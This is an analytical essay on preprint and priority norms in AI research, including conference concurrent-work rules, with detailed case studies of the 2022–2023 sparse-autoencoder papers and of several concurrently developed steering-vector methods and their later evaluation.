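For *Everyone Else Does It*, interviewers asked 15 people when and why they posted preprints, talking to each for about an hour. Eight were AI researchers, four studied human-computer interaction (how people use computers) and three did both. Seven were PhD students, and the most senior had more than 30 years of experience. The interviewers found most of them by email and a few through the social media site X. Two of the study's authors sorted the transcripts into themes.

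The most common motive was visibility, which thirteen participants said mattered when they decided whether to post. Nine described preprinting as a norm in their community, and one had picked it up from her adviser without discussing it. Eleven complained about poor or overly strict peer review, and seven about how long it takes. Thirteen also talked about the pace of the field, and some of them brought up scooping in that context. The study does not report how many feared it.

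One PhD student called arXiv "kind of like an insurance," mainly against losing citations. He explained that people who are writing papers need something to cite, and if your work isn't available that year, they will cite someone else's. This can happen even when no rival has the same result. Other participants described the risk of being scooped. One recalled two very similar preprints dated two days apart and thought that either team would have been scooped if it had not posted. Another expected that if he waited a year or more for a conference to accept a paper, someone else would usually have published the idea by then.

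The same researcher gave the study's clearest account of a shortened project. He said that one could once spend a year defining a good problem and making the work solid, but that he now looks for easier problems and either does them quickly or gives them up. He was describing the field's general pace, including the pressure he felt from social media, so a particular rival may not have been the cause.

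Several participants had also started to post their papers earlier, around the time of submission instead of after a conference accepted them. At least one of them did so after his field's main conference dropped a rule that required authors to keep a paper anonymous, with no preprint and no announcement, for a period before they submitted it.

Ten of the 15 worried about quality control. One complained about overclaiming and "incomplete work in progress," and a professor thought there was a lot of garbage on arXiv, including papers that nobody would accept. But eight thought that neither preprints nor published papers were better by default.

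A study of this kind can show what reasons people have, but it is a poor guide to how common those reasons are. The paper acknowledges that its sample is small, leans towards PhD students and consists of people with strong opinions. It also records what people believe about scooping, which can differ a lot from what happens, as the survey of structural biologists showed. Some researchers have the opposite fear, that posting a preprint will help a rival publish first. *Everyone Else Does It* found little support for this in earlier research.

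### Flag-planting

*Flag-planting* means publishing a thin or early result mainly to claim an idea. Critics object that such work is often wrong and hard to replace with better work. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* attributes this to reviewers, who are harder on a corrected version of a published study than on a flawed study that is the first of its kind. A team that spends three extra months getting the answer right may therefore have more trouble publishing than the team that rushed.

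The discussion responds to a 2021 proposal by van Miltenburg and colleagues, who hoped to reduce flag-planting by having researchers in natural language processing (NLP) *preregister* their studies, which means publishing their hypotheses and methods before running any experiments. The dialogue's two invented speakers, Zeny and Socart, discuss a case in which two researchers, Ann and Bob, plan the same experiment and both fear being scooped. Bob hurries to register the plan, while Ann hurries to run the experiment and publish. Zeny prefers Bob's approach because rushed experiments are more likely to be flawed. Socart replies that Bob has claimed the idea with very little work and may discourage Ann from continuing. If she stops and he never does the experiment properly, nobody will have a result. Socart also expects people to claim more ideas if claiming them takes less work.

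Socart's argument also applies to preprints, though less strongly, because a preprint has to contain some results. Researchers can claim an idea with much less work by posting a first version with one experiment on one model than by writing a full paper.

Mishkin and colleagues defend posting a paper once it is written up and could be submitted to a conference. The complaint about flag-planting is that people post before that point, and Mishkin and colleagues could still object to that. But both kinds of paper get the same kind of date, so anyone who goes by dates alone will credit a thin preprint from March over a thorough one from April.

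The two sides differ on who benefits. Mishkin and colleagues argue that the posting date protects unknown researchers, who have the most trouble getting past reviewers and the most to lose if somebody famous has the same idea. Socart points out that laboratories with more resources can finish experiments faster. If a student posts a promising first result, a large laboratory could produce the thorough version within weeks. The student would have the earlier date but possibly not the citations, as happened for a while with SiLU.

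The harm done by posting an unfinished paper to claim an idea depends largely on whether other people then stop working on it. If Bob posts first and Ann carries on, he has done little harm to her and none to science. Her decision to continue will depend in part on whether a conference would still accept her paper.

### How long two papers count as concurrent

Conferences answer that question differently in their rules on concurrent work. In NLP, the rules are set by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the field's leading conferences. ACL's *New Policies for Submission, Review and Citation* describes how a working group drew them up after a survey of members and a meeting in Vancouver in 2017. ACL Rolling Review, the submission system for ACL conferences, still listed the policy in 2026. The 2026 rules for the machine-learning conferences are in ICML's *Peer-review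 Ethics* and in the guides for NeurIPS authors and ICLR reviewers.

| Conference | Another paper is concurrent if | Preprints | What authors must do about concurrent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | it became public less than two months before the deadline | No separate rule | Nothing, though they may discuss it |
| NeurIPS 2026 | it appeared online after 1 March, about nine weeks before the deadline | Same as published papers | Cite and discuss it, and compare results where feasible |
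| ICLR 2026 | a peer-reviewed venue published it in the two months before the deadline | Authors never have to compare their work with a paper that is only on arXiv | Nothing, though ICLR strongly encourages them to cite what they know of |
| ACL | it appeared less than three months before the deadline | Same window for comparisons, but refereed papers take priority for citation | No comparison that needs new experiments or in-depth analysis |

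If a rival posts a preprint 75 days before the submission deadline, ACL conferences treat it as concurrent work, while ICML and NeurIPS treat it as prior work. ICLR doesn't require researchers to compare their work with the preprint unless a peer-reviewed venue has also published it.

The protection does not cover work that the authors used. NeurIPS counts any paper that influenced a submission as prior work, whatever its date, and gives extra scrutiny to submissions that closely resemble a concurrent paper, in case of plagiarism. ICML requires authors to cite publications that significantly influenced them, and it denies the two-month allowance to papers that share an author with the submission. For 2026 ICML also tightened its rules against what it calls "thinly sliced contributions," large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme. This should discourage a team from posting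 several thin papers at once to claim priority, but it does not stop a team from posting just one.

These windows help a team that is almost finished when a rival's paper appears. A team that saw a rival's preprint on 10 March 2026 had until 6 May to submit to NeurIPS under the rule's protection. If it needed until the summer, it would lose that protection, because the preprint would presumably be prior work by the next year's deadline. So a rule meant to be fair to the slower team can also give it a reason to cut its experiments short. The team could instead wait and submit to ICLR in the autumn. If ICLR kept its 2026 rule, the team would not have to compare its work with a rival paper that was still a preprint.

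The rules also mean that a preprint protects its author less than Mishkin and colleagues suggest. The date proves who was first, but ICLR tells reviewers that they can't reject a paper for lacking a comparison with a preprint. Under ACL's *Reviewer Guidelines*, reviewers should point out a relevant preprint that a paper missed but generally shouldn't penalise the omission, especially if the preprint is recent or little cited, as an unknown student's is likely to be.

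It is hard to say whether reviewers follow these rules. The only evidence seems to be Socart's complaint that they ignore the three-month limit, which he attributes to their wish to keep the field moving quickly. He gives no count, but someone could make one by searching the reviews of accepted papers, which NeurIPS publishes, for demands for a comparison with a paper inside the three-month window. The reviews of rejected papers are public only if the authors agree, so the count would miss many of the cases in which a broken rule did the most harm.

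### Work labelled as unfinished

AI safety researchers often publish a result before it is ready and say so. Some call it an interim report, as Lee Sharkey and others did with the early work on sparse autoencoders that both 2023 teams cite. Authors on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum often begin a post with an "epistemic status" line stating how confident they are and sometimes how long they spent on the work. Typically, an author might warn that they spent two weekends on the experiment and expect the main result to hold, but not the explanation.

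Workshops are a more formal way to share unfinished work. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invited work at any stage for the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. The deadline was 8 May, two days after the NeurIPS deadline. The workshop does not formally publish its papers, and NeurIPS permits submissions to such workshops, so a team could send the same work to both in the same week.

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes collections of short notes called Circuits Updates. In the June 2024 update, which included a comparison of several sparse autoencoder designs, the team said that some notes were early research it expected to publish more on in the coming months, and that others were minor points that would probably never become a paper. It asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague might present for a few minutes at a lab meeting, "rather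 than a mature paper."

This is a sensible way to share small findings, many of which would otherwise never be heard of outside the company. Other teams also learn what Anthropic is working on, which could save them from duplicating it. But researchers can also use such a note to claim priority, because it is dated and they have already excused its weaknesses. Outsiders can't see which purpose the researchers had in mind, though they can check whether the promised paper follows.

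Many people learn of a result from someone else's citation, which normally gives the authors, year and title. A warning that the work is unfinished has a fair chance of being repeated if it is in the title, as "interim report" can be, but a warning in the opening paragraph reaches only those who open the document. The NeurIPS preprint template prints "Preprint. Work in progress." at the foot of the page whether the paper is half done or ready to submit, so readers can't tell from it how complete the work is.

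The June 2024 update itself contains a small example of a finding repeated without a known doubt. In February of that year, the Anthropic team had reported training sparse autoencoders with a different penalty, based on the tanh function. It improved the trade-off between L0 and reconstruction error, but the team abandoned it because the latents were harder to interpret. In one part of the June update, the team reconsidered this result because newer designs also had many latents that were active unusually often, and these were mostly interpretable when few latents were active at once. The tanh result might therefore "not have been as pathological as previously thought." Elsewhere in the same update, the team cited the February finding as an example of better scores accompanying worse latents, without mentioning this doubt.

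This omission is minor. The second passage is accurate about what the team found and did in February, and different people may have written the two parts. The doubt was also new and not part of the original label. But if a caveat in one part of a document can be left out of another, a stranger citing a forum post from memory seems unlikely to reliably include its caveats. To find out how often caveats are repeated, one could collect papers that cite Circuits Updates or interim reports and count how many describe the result as preliminary.

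### Losing credit or running out of time

Fear of being scooped is only one reason to hurry. Many AI safety researchers think that AI systems as capable as people (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) may arrive within a few years. If they are right, a safety result published after a two-year review may be too late to be useful, even if nobody else was working on it.

Both motives appear in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article about how the field has separated itself from universities. Its reporter writes that machine-learning researchers use preprint servers partly to reduce the odds of being scooped. Jacob Hilton, head of the Alignment Research Center, imagines someone who expects AGI to take off within two years and so feels there is no time to stand around writing. Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, complains that even the fastest conferences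 take about three months, which he likens to three years elsewhere. His complaint fits either motive, since a slow conference delays both the credit for a result and its use.

No published survey seems to have asked AI safety researchers how much they fear being scooped, or whether that fear has made them release work early. The evidence is therefore a small amount of testimony. The statement about scooping in Transformer is the reporter's and concerns machine learning in general. Hilton was describing a hypothetical person. The interviewees in *Everyone Else Does It* worked in AI or human-computer interaction, and the study does not identify any of them as safety researchers.

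Some testimony also suggests that credit isn't the main motive. The AI professor David Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. According to Transformer, he most often heard that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. A person who mainly wanted credit would probably find the time. But Krueger asked why people didn't publish in those venues, not why they publish early, and few people like to admit that they worry about credit.

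The two motives lead to different behaviour in several situations:

| Situation | If researchers fear losing credit | If researchers think time is short |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | They keep results to themselves until they can post a dated paper | They tell anyone who could use the results, including rivals |
| When another team publishes first | They stress what is different about their own version | They are glad to have the answer and move on |
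| When nobody else is working on the problem | They take their time | They hurry anyway |
| When a result is useful but too small for a paper | They save it for a later paper | They post it as a note |

Researchers' motives for hurrying could be partly tested without asking them, by comparing how long teams spend on crowded and neglected problems. If teams hurry only on the crowded ones, credit is a more likely explanation than the belief that time is short. But crowded problems may also be the ones researchers consider most urgent, which is a version of the difficulty that Hill and Stein had with important proteins. A change in conference rules would help to separate the two motives. When a conference stops requiring authors to keep their papers offline before submission, they can claim priority earlier, but AGI is no nearer. If teams then begin to release less complete work, the belief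 that time is short can't explain the change.

A survey could also borrow Hill and Stein's method of randomly varying a hypothetical project. Half the respondents would read that another team is probably working on the same question, and the other half that nobody is. Separately, half would read that the result will matter only if it comes out within a year, and half that it will be just as useful in ten years. The respondents would say how many more weeks they would spend on the project. Because the two details vary independently, the answers would show how much each one shortens that time.

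Many people probably have both motives, and the second can strengthen the first. Someone who thinks there are only a few years left may want a job at a leading AI safety group as soon as possible, and they need published work to get one. Competition for places is already severe. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, the mentoring programme, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. A preprint this month may help such an applicant more than a better one in six months, even if no other team has the same idea.

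Internal review can keep researchers at AI companies from posting early. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that papers and blog posts there had to pass an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, who were mostly concerned with how the work would look. A team that finishes first may still be scooped, because an outside group with the same result can post it without asking permission.

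## Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors from several groups at once, 2022 to 2023

The two 2023 papers on sparse autoencoders came out nineteen days apart, but the method had been public since December 2022. That month Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, posted *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Trenton Bricken, later first author on the Anthropic paper, had given them comments on it.

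Sharkey, Braun and Millidge wanted to know whether an SAE finds the directions that a network really uses, or only some directions that happen to reconstruct its activations well. Nobody can check this on a real model, because nobody knows the true directions. So they made artificial activations by mixing a few known directions at a time, out of twice as many directions as dimensions. They trained SAEs on the mixtures and scored each dictionary with the mean max cosine similarity:

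$$\mathrm{MMCS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\,\cos(\mathbf{g}_i,\mathbf{d}_j).$$

The $\mathbf{g}_i$ are the $n$ true directions and the $\mathbf{d}_j$ are the learned ones. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the learned directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the best matches have cosines of 1 and 0.8, and the score is their average, 0.9.

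To their slight surprise, the SAEs recovered the true directions almost completely. The sparsity penalty worked over a range of nearly a factor of ten, and dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary still did well. Their results on a real six-layer language model were much less clear. They reasoned that dictionaries of different sizes should match if they contained the true directions, since incorrect dictionaries could differ in many ways, but the dictionaries often didn't match.

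Sharkey's team published anyway, warning that the post was not "a polished research product," and left out the code to save time. They said they hurried so that other people could build on the result in parallel. People who mainly want to keep an idea for themselves don't usually urge others to start work on it, although from the outside the early post looks a lot like an attempt to claim priority. Bricken and colleagues write that the team deserves credit for concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several approaches.

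Sharkey evidently wrote a later comment assessing the post, since the commenter mentions supervising the Cunningham paper. He guessed that the post had saved this line of research between 0.1 and 4 months, and he thought the two papers that followed partly vindicated Conjecture's policy of publishing "quick, scrappy results." Even the top of his range is a small gain, though one might expect him to be generous in judging his own work.

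Publishing early also had drawbacks. The post included a very tentative estimate that a model whose activations are 256 numbers long might hold more than 100,000 features, in which case SAEs for the largest models could cost more to train than the models themselves. Sharkey later regretted giving a figure, because many people read too much into it despite the qualifications. He also strongly suspected that the team had not trained its language-model SAEs for long enough. The team had also divided the sparsity penalty by the size of the dictionary, which made the right setting harder to find. He recalled that Logan Smith spotted this mistake while working on the Cunningham paper.

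### Nine months in public view

Between the interim report and the two papers, much of the work took place on public forums.

| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | The interim report |
| 30 April 2023 | A brief update by the same three people, with more encouraging results on a tiny language model |
| June 2023 | Replications of the interim report, on artificial data and then on small language models |
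| July 2023 | Posts reporting over 600 interpretable latents in a small model, and better interpretability scores than other methods gave |
| 15 September 2023 | The Cunningham preprint |
| 4 October 2023 | *Towards Monosemanticity* |

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge date the work in their April post, *Minor sparse coding update*, mainly to January and February. The July posts matter more for priority because they already contained a version of the Cunningham preprint's main claim, that SAE latents are easier to interpret than the directions other methods find. If the finding is dated by those posts instead of the preprint, it came about eleven weeks before the Anthropic paper, not nineteen days.

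By early June, Bricken had replicated the toy result too. The two teams were also reading each other's drafts. Cunningham and colleagues thank Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to the Anthropic paper, for comments on an earlier version of theirs. The Anthropic team thanks Cunningham, Smith, Robert Huben and Aidan Ewart, who all co-wrote the Cunningham paper, for detailed comments. The teams had influenced each other from the start, since an appendix to the interim report tests an idea from a 2022 paper led by Bricken.

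This makes a hostile race unlikely. Each team probably stood to gain by being first, so the pair may still fit the definition of a priority race, but people who are badly afraid of a rival don't usually let the rival read their draft. (Reading one another's drafts did not prevent every mistake. The Anthropic paper describes the model in the interim report as having one layer, when it had six.)

Neither team could claim to have invented the basic idea. Cunningham and colleagues describe their approach as similar to that of Yun and colleagues, who applied dictionary learning to a language model in 2021, and the Anthropic team says that its decomposition is not new. At most, either team could claim to be the first to show convincingly that a sparse autoencoder works on a language model. What counts as convincing is a matter of taste, which may be one reason there was no public quarrel over priority.

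### Two versions of the same method

Three days after the Anthropic paper came out, Robert Huben (2023) compared its method with his own group's in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*. He warned that he hadn't given Anthropic a chance to correct him. The table adds some details from the papers themselves.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model | Mainly the residual stream | Activations of the MLP layer |
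| Language models | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with 6 and 24 layers | A one-layer model they trained themselves |
| Numbers per activation | 512 and 1,024 | 512 |
| Data for training each SAE | About 10 million activations | 8 billion activations |
| Encoder and decoder | Tied | Untied |
| Latents that stop firing | Left alone | Restarted during training |

The *residual stream* is a running total that each layer of a model reads from and adds its results to. An *MLP layer* is a block of ordinary neurons inside a layer, and its activations are the values those neurons compute before the result is added to the stream. The two teams were therefore studying different kinds of numbers.

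The two teams also differed in the size of the models they studied and the amount of data they used. Huben puts the larger Pythia model used by Cunningham and colleagues at 300 million parameters and Anthropic's model at roughly 200,000, a ratio of about 1,500, not counting the parameters that only convert between words and numbers. But Anthropic trained its SAEs on about 800 times as much data. Cunningham and colleagues were testing whether the method works at all on a realistic model, while the Anthropic team wanted to see how well it could work on the simplest model that still seemed mysterious.

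Written on one line, the formula given earlier for the Cunningham SAE is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = M^{T}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b})$$

The Anthropic team's is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\bigr)+\mathbf{b}_d$$

Here $\mathbf{b}_d$ is a learned baseline that the SAE subtracts from each activation at the start and adds back at the end. The larger difference is that the first SAE is *tied*, meaning it uses the same matrix $M$ to detect its latents and to write the reconstruction. The second is *untied*, with an encoder $W_e$ to detect latents and a separate decoder $W_d$ to write the reconstruction.

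Tying the encoder and decoder halves the memory needed and leaves only one direction to interpret for each latent. It also fits the expectation that the direction that reveals a concept is the one that represents it. But a tied encoder can misread concepts whose directions overlap. Suppose that two latents have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and that only the first concept is present, with strength 1. The activation is then (1, 0), and the encoder computes dot products of 1 and 0.6, so the second latent fires although its concept is absent. An offset of −0.6 would prevent this, but it would also reduce the second latent's reading from 1 to 0.4 when only its concept is present with strength 1.

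An untied encoder could instead use (1, −0.75) to detect the first concept and (0, 1.25) to detect the second. Each gives exactly 1 when only its own concept is present and 0 when only the other is. Bricken and colleagues saw something like this in their trained SAEs. Where several latents had similar decoder directions, their encoder directions were further apart, which reduced the confusion between them.

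The teams agreed about tying the encoder and decoder weights more than their formulas suggest. Cunningham and colleagues found that tying did no harm on the residual stream but sometimes hurt on MLP activations, which Anthropic studied. There, many latents never fired when the weights were tied, and more stayed active with separate matrices. So each team may have chosen what suited its own part of the model. Huben thought the existing measures of interpretability were too crude to settle which design was better.

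### How each team decided that latents meant something

Both teams needed a test other than reconstruction error. Cunningham and colleagues relied mostly on a technique that OpenAI researchers had published a few months earlier. GPT-4 reads five pieces of text on which a latent is strongly active and describes what the latent responds to. GPT-3.5 then uses that description to predict how active the latent will be on ten other pieces, half of them chosen because the latent is strongly active on them. The latent's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activations.

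The first five latents in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57, so many descriptions predicted a latent's behavior poorly. But on average, latents in the early layers scored far better than random directions, individual residual-stream dimensions or directions from older statistical methods. This advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4 of Pythia-70M, independent component analysis, one of the older methods, did about as well, and in the final layer the SAEs showed hardly any improvement. Cunningham and colleagues suspected that the scoring method was partly responsible, because late latents are often easier to understand from their effect on the output than from the text that activates them.

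Their other main test measured how precisely the latents pinpoint a particular behaviour. The model had to complete sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", and the researchers edited its activations to make it give a different name. To get the same change, they needed to edit fewer SAE latents than directions from principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data. This is better evidence that a latent matters to the model than a plausible description of the latent would be.

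The Anthropic team trusted human judgement most. Adam Jermyn scored 412 samples from 162 latents and neurons without being told which were which. The scores, out of 14, reflected how confident and specific his interpretation was and how well it fitted what he saw. The median was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, where 0 meant he could not form a hypothesis. Jermyn co-wrote the paper, and he may sometimes have guessed which he was looking at because latents fire much more rarely than neurons. But bias alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

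Anthropic used its language model Claude for the automated scoring, which gave similar results. In one test, Claude read a description of a latent or neuron and predicted whether that latent or neuron would make a given word fragment more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The team also tested for two errors that a second team using the same method would probably have repeated. An SAE might pick up patterns in the text unrelated to how the model works, so the team trained one on a model with shuffled weights. Many of its latents fired on a single word, and the team could make little sense of the rest. A latent might also be an accident of one training run, so they trained a second language model that differed only in its random starting point. The typical latent had a counterpart in the second model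 with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron.

Neither team's SAEs captured everything. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely next words it is choosing among) rose from 25 to 40. Anthropic's main SAE preserved 79 percent of the MLP layer's contribution to prediction. Both results were encouraging, but one can't tell from them which SAE was better, because the first is an absolute drop in performance and the second is a share of one layer's contribution.

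### Replication, race or common descent

Huben thought both teams had been pleasantly surprised to learn of each other's work, and that the overlap served as "a form of replication." The Anthropic team had studied a model with only one layer, so it cited others' success with multilayer models as evidence that its result would hold in larger models. It also took that success as a sign that the latents reflect the model and not only its training text.

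Informal replication is good at ruling out errors specific to one team. The teams used different language models and separate code, studied different activations, and mostly used different judges. A bug in one team's training code, or a quirk of Anthropic's small, unusual model, is very unlikely to have produced both results.

The studies also took their method from the same earlier work and measured interpretability partly with the same OpenAI technique. All their language models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. Both teams assumed that models represent concepts as directions in their activations, with only a few active at once. Sharkey later doubted that SAEs find the units most important to the network. He thought they find separable directions in the activations, probably at too fine a grain.

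One shared flaw is easy to demonstrate. Both SAEs pay a penalty proportional to the strength of each latent. If a latent's true strength is $a$ and the SAE reports $s$, it tries to minimise

$$(s-a)^2+\lambda s,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at $s=a-\lambda/2$. With $a=2$ and $\lambda=1$, the SAE reports 1.5, even though it has found exactly the right direction. Sharkey pointed out this tendency to undershoot in his look back at the interim report, and another reader, who had thought that the penalty was just what one wanted, worked through much the same example. A third or fourth paper with the same penalty would have had the same bias and agreed with the first two. Researchers started to look for better penalties and activation rules in 2024.

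A commenter on Huben's post instead saw the coincidence as a sign of multiple discovery. The commenter argued that many teams are racing for the easy results and none is critical, so anyone who wanted to slow the research down would have to stop them all. Sharkey's estimate that his post saved at most four months fits the claim that no single team was critical. There is much less evidence of a race. The two teams also started from the same post and commented on each other's drafts, so their similar results are weaker evidence of inevitability than results from unconnected teams would be. If the approach in the interim report had been a dead end, both teams might have wasted the same year on it.

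### Nanda's deliberate replication

In October 2023 a third person repeated the work on purpose. The Anthropic team had invited Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside the company, and several others to comment on its paper. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda (2023) described training his own SAEs on an openly available one-layer model with 2,048 neurons. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics processor.

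The core results held up. Six of the first eight latents he examined, excluding those that almost never fired, seemed interpretable. He said he hadn't studied this rigorously, and a sample of eight is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35 to 97 percent. His SAE preserved 92 percent of the MLP layer's contribution to prediction. Its encoder and decoder weights were not tied, and the two directions for a typical latent had a cosine of only 0.5, which puts them about 60 degrees apart. This is evidence against tying the weights for MLP activations, where Cunningham and colleagues already had doubts about it, but it doesn't settle whether tying works for the residual stream.

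One of Nanda's results did not match Anthropic's. About 60 percent of his latents fired on fewer than one word fragment in 10,000. In Anthropic's main SAE, about 4 percent of latents were dead and another 7 percent were extremely rare, by a stricter definition of rarity. Nanda's rare latents had nearly identical encoder directions, and another SAE with a different random start found the same direction. He could not explain what the direction meant. He suggested that his simpler way of restarting unused latents might explain the difference from Anthropic's result. A commenter thought the rare latents were gradually dying, and that this slowed down as they fired less, because a latent only learns when it fires.

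He also disclosed a bug in how he had kept the decoder's directions at a fixed length, which he said might have affected his other results. He released his code and two trained SAEs, so other people could investigate the bug and the rare latents. One commenter plotted Nanda's latents against a figure in the Anthropic paper to test the theory about dying latents, with mixed results.

Nanda was not independent enough for a strict test, since the Anthropic team had discussed its preliminary results with him and advised him on training. But he had set out to check the paper, so he asked some questions that a parallel team has no particular reason to ask, such as whether latents that rarely fire were a problem with the method or with one implementation.

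### Several recipes for a steering vector

More groups began working on steering vectors in 2023. The term goes back at least to Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), who searched by trial and adjustment for a vector that would make a model produce a chosen sentence in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. The groups that followed in 2023 mostly calculated a direction from the model's own activations instead, but they differed in which activations they used.

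Kenneth Li and colleagues wanted models to give fewer false answers. Their method, described in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), starts from questions with answers that people have labelled true or false. For each of the model's *attention heads*, the small units that move information between words, they trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones. They kept the heads where the classifier did best and, while the model was writing, pushed the activations of those heads towards the true side:

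$$\mathbf{x}_h \rightarrow \mathbf{x}_h+\alpha\,\sigma_h\,\boldsymbol{\theta}_h.$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\theta}_h$ is the direction from the average false answer to the average true one in head $h$, $\sigma_h$ is how much activations normally vary along that direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength the researcher chooses. Scaling by $\sigma_h$ makes the same $\alpha$ give a comparable push in every head.

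Alexander Turner and colleagues needed no labelled data. In activation addition, the method of *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), one picks two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate," runs the model on each and records the activations at one layer. The steering vector is

$$\mathbf{v}=c\,(\mathbf{h}_{+}-\mathbf{h}_{-}),$$

where $c$ sets the strength. The researcher adds it to the residual stream at the same layer while the model processes a new prompt. Turner's team chose both the strength and the layer by trying several values. As they expected from earlier work by Subramani's team and others, the middle layers worked best.

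A single pair of prompts differs in many ways besides the intended one. "Love" and "Hate" have different letters and appear in different phrases, and all of that goes into the vector. In October, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, described a method that uses many contrasting prompts. They computed the difference between activations for each pair and took the main direction along which these differences lie. In December, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, simply averaged the differences:

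$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\mathbf{h}_{+}^{(i)}-\mathbf{h}_{-}^{(i)}\bigr).$$

Their pairs were multiple-choice questions, identical except for the answer letter at the end. One answer showed the behaviour of interest, such as flattering the user, and the other did not.

The last two calculations often give nearly the same direction, but they can differ completely. If the differences from two pairs are (1, 3) and (1, −3), their average is (1, 0), which is what the pairs have in common. But the differences are largest along (0, 1), where they point opposite ways, so a method based on the largest differences would return a direction with no consistent relation to the behaviour. With good pairs this shouldn't happen, but two groups that report success with "the honesty direction" may not have found the same direction.

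Two groups posted preprints even closer together, dated 23 and 24 October 2023, on how models learn from examples in a prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a model will usually answer "slow." Todd, Li and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, and Hendel, Geva and Globerson, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, both found that the model condenses the task into a vector. When researchers insert this vector into a run without examples, the model still gives opposites.

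The two groups extracted the vector differently. Hendel's group took the model's activation at the final arrow, at a middle layer, and substituted it for the corresponding activation in the new run. Todd's group found the attention heads that contributed most to getting such tasks right, averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task, and added the sum of these averages to the new run. Hendel's method shows that one activation can carry enough information to specify the task. Todd's also shows which parts of the model put the information there, so neither paper made the other redundant.

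### Dates and family ties

| Method | First preprint | What the researcher must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention | June 2023 | Answers labelled true or false |
| Activation addition | August 2023 | One pair of prompts |
| Representation engineering | October 2023 | Many contrasting prompts |
| Function vectors | 23 October 2023 | Examples of a task |
| Task vectors | 24 October 2023 | Examples of a task |
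| Contrastive activation addition | December 2023 | Many questions with paired answers |

The first two rows would swap places if forum posts counted, because Turner and his collaborators described activation addition on LessWrong in May 2023. Later citations can also reverse the order, as happened with the two SAE papers. *Angular Steering* (2025) dates contrastive activation addition to August 2024, when it appeared at an ACL conference, and activation addition to October 2024, presumably the date of a revised version.

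These methods also share some of their authors and assumptions. Turner was an author of both addition papers, and contrastive activation addition extends his earlier method, so it should not count as an independent discovery. Li and colleagues describe the idea that models have interpretable directions which affect their behavior as a common theme of earlier research, and all six methods rely on a similar assumption. However, the groups wrote their own code and chose their own tests. Li's team used LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna, and Turner's used models that included GPT-2-XL and OPT, so the basic effect is not limited to one model family.

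### What the agreement on steering left open

By the end of 2023, several groups had reported that adding a steering vector to a model's activations changes the model's behaviour on average. But a vector that works on average can still have the opposite effect on many inputs. If it raises a score by 3 points on 60 percent of inputs and lowers it by 2 points on the other 40 percent, the average gain is 1 point, and two groups that report only averages will agree that the vector works.

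In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive activation addition on many behaviours and found that its effect varied greatly from one input to another. For some behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on a substantial share of inputs. The vectors often still worked when prompts were reworded, but for several behaviours a reasonable change of wording made them fail.

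Some of the variation came from biases in the questions, such as which letter marked the answer the researchers wanted. Averaging over more pairs reduces random error but does not necessarily remove such a bias. If the wanted answer is "A" more often than "B," the vector will contain some bias toward "A." A second group that used the same questions would get the same bias and could mistake the match for confirmation.

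The 2023 papers also left open whether steering works better than prompting. Rimsky and colleagues tested their vectors together with written instructions and reported that the vectors had an additional effect. But each group used its own behaviours and scores, so nobody could rank the methods. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a common test, *AxBench*, using hundreds of concepts and two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2. Another language model graded each steered answer on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero, so a vector could not score well by making the model write incoherently about the right subject.

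Plain prompting beat every existing steering method tested, and fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, came second. SAE latents did poorly at both steering and detecting whether a concept was present in a text. The simple difference between averages was among the best methods for detection but much less good for steering. A direction can therefore be excellent for detecting a concept without being good for steering, so agreement between two papers about detection is little evidence about steering.

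Steering can still be useful for changing a model's behaviour when it ignores instructions, or for testing whether a direction has the role it seems to have, because a prompt can't do either as directly. But someone choosing a practical way to control a model in 2023 could have read half a dozen mutually supporting papers without learning that a well-written prompt would probably work better.

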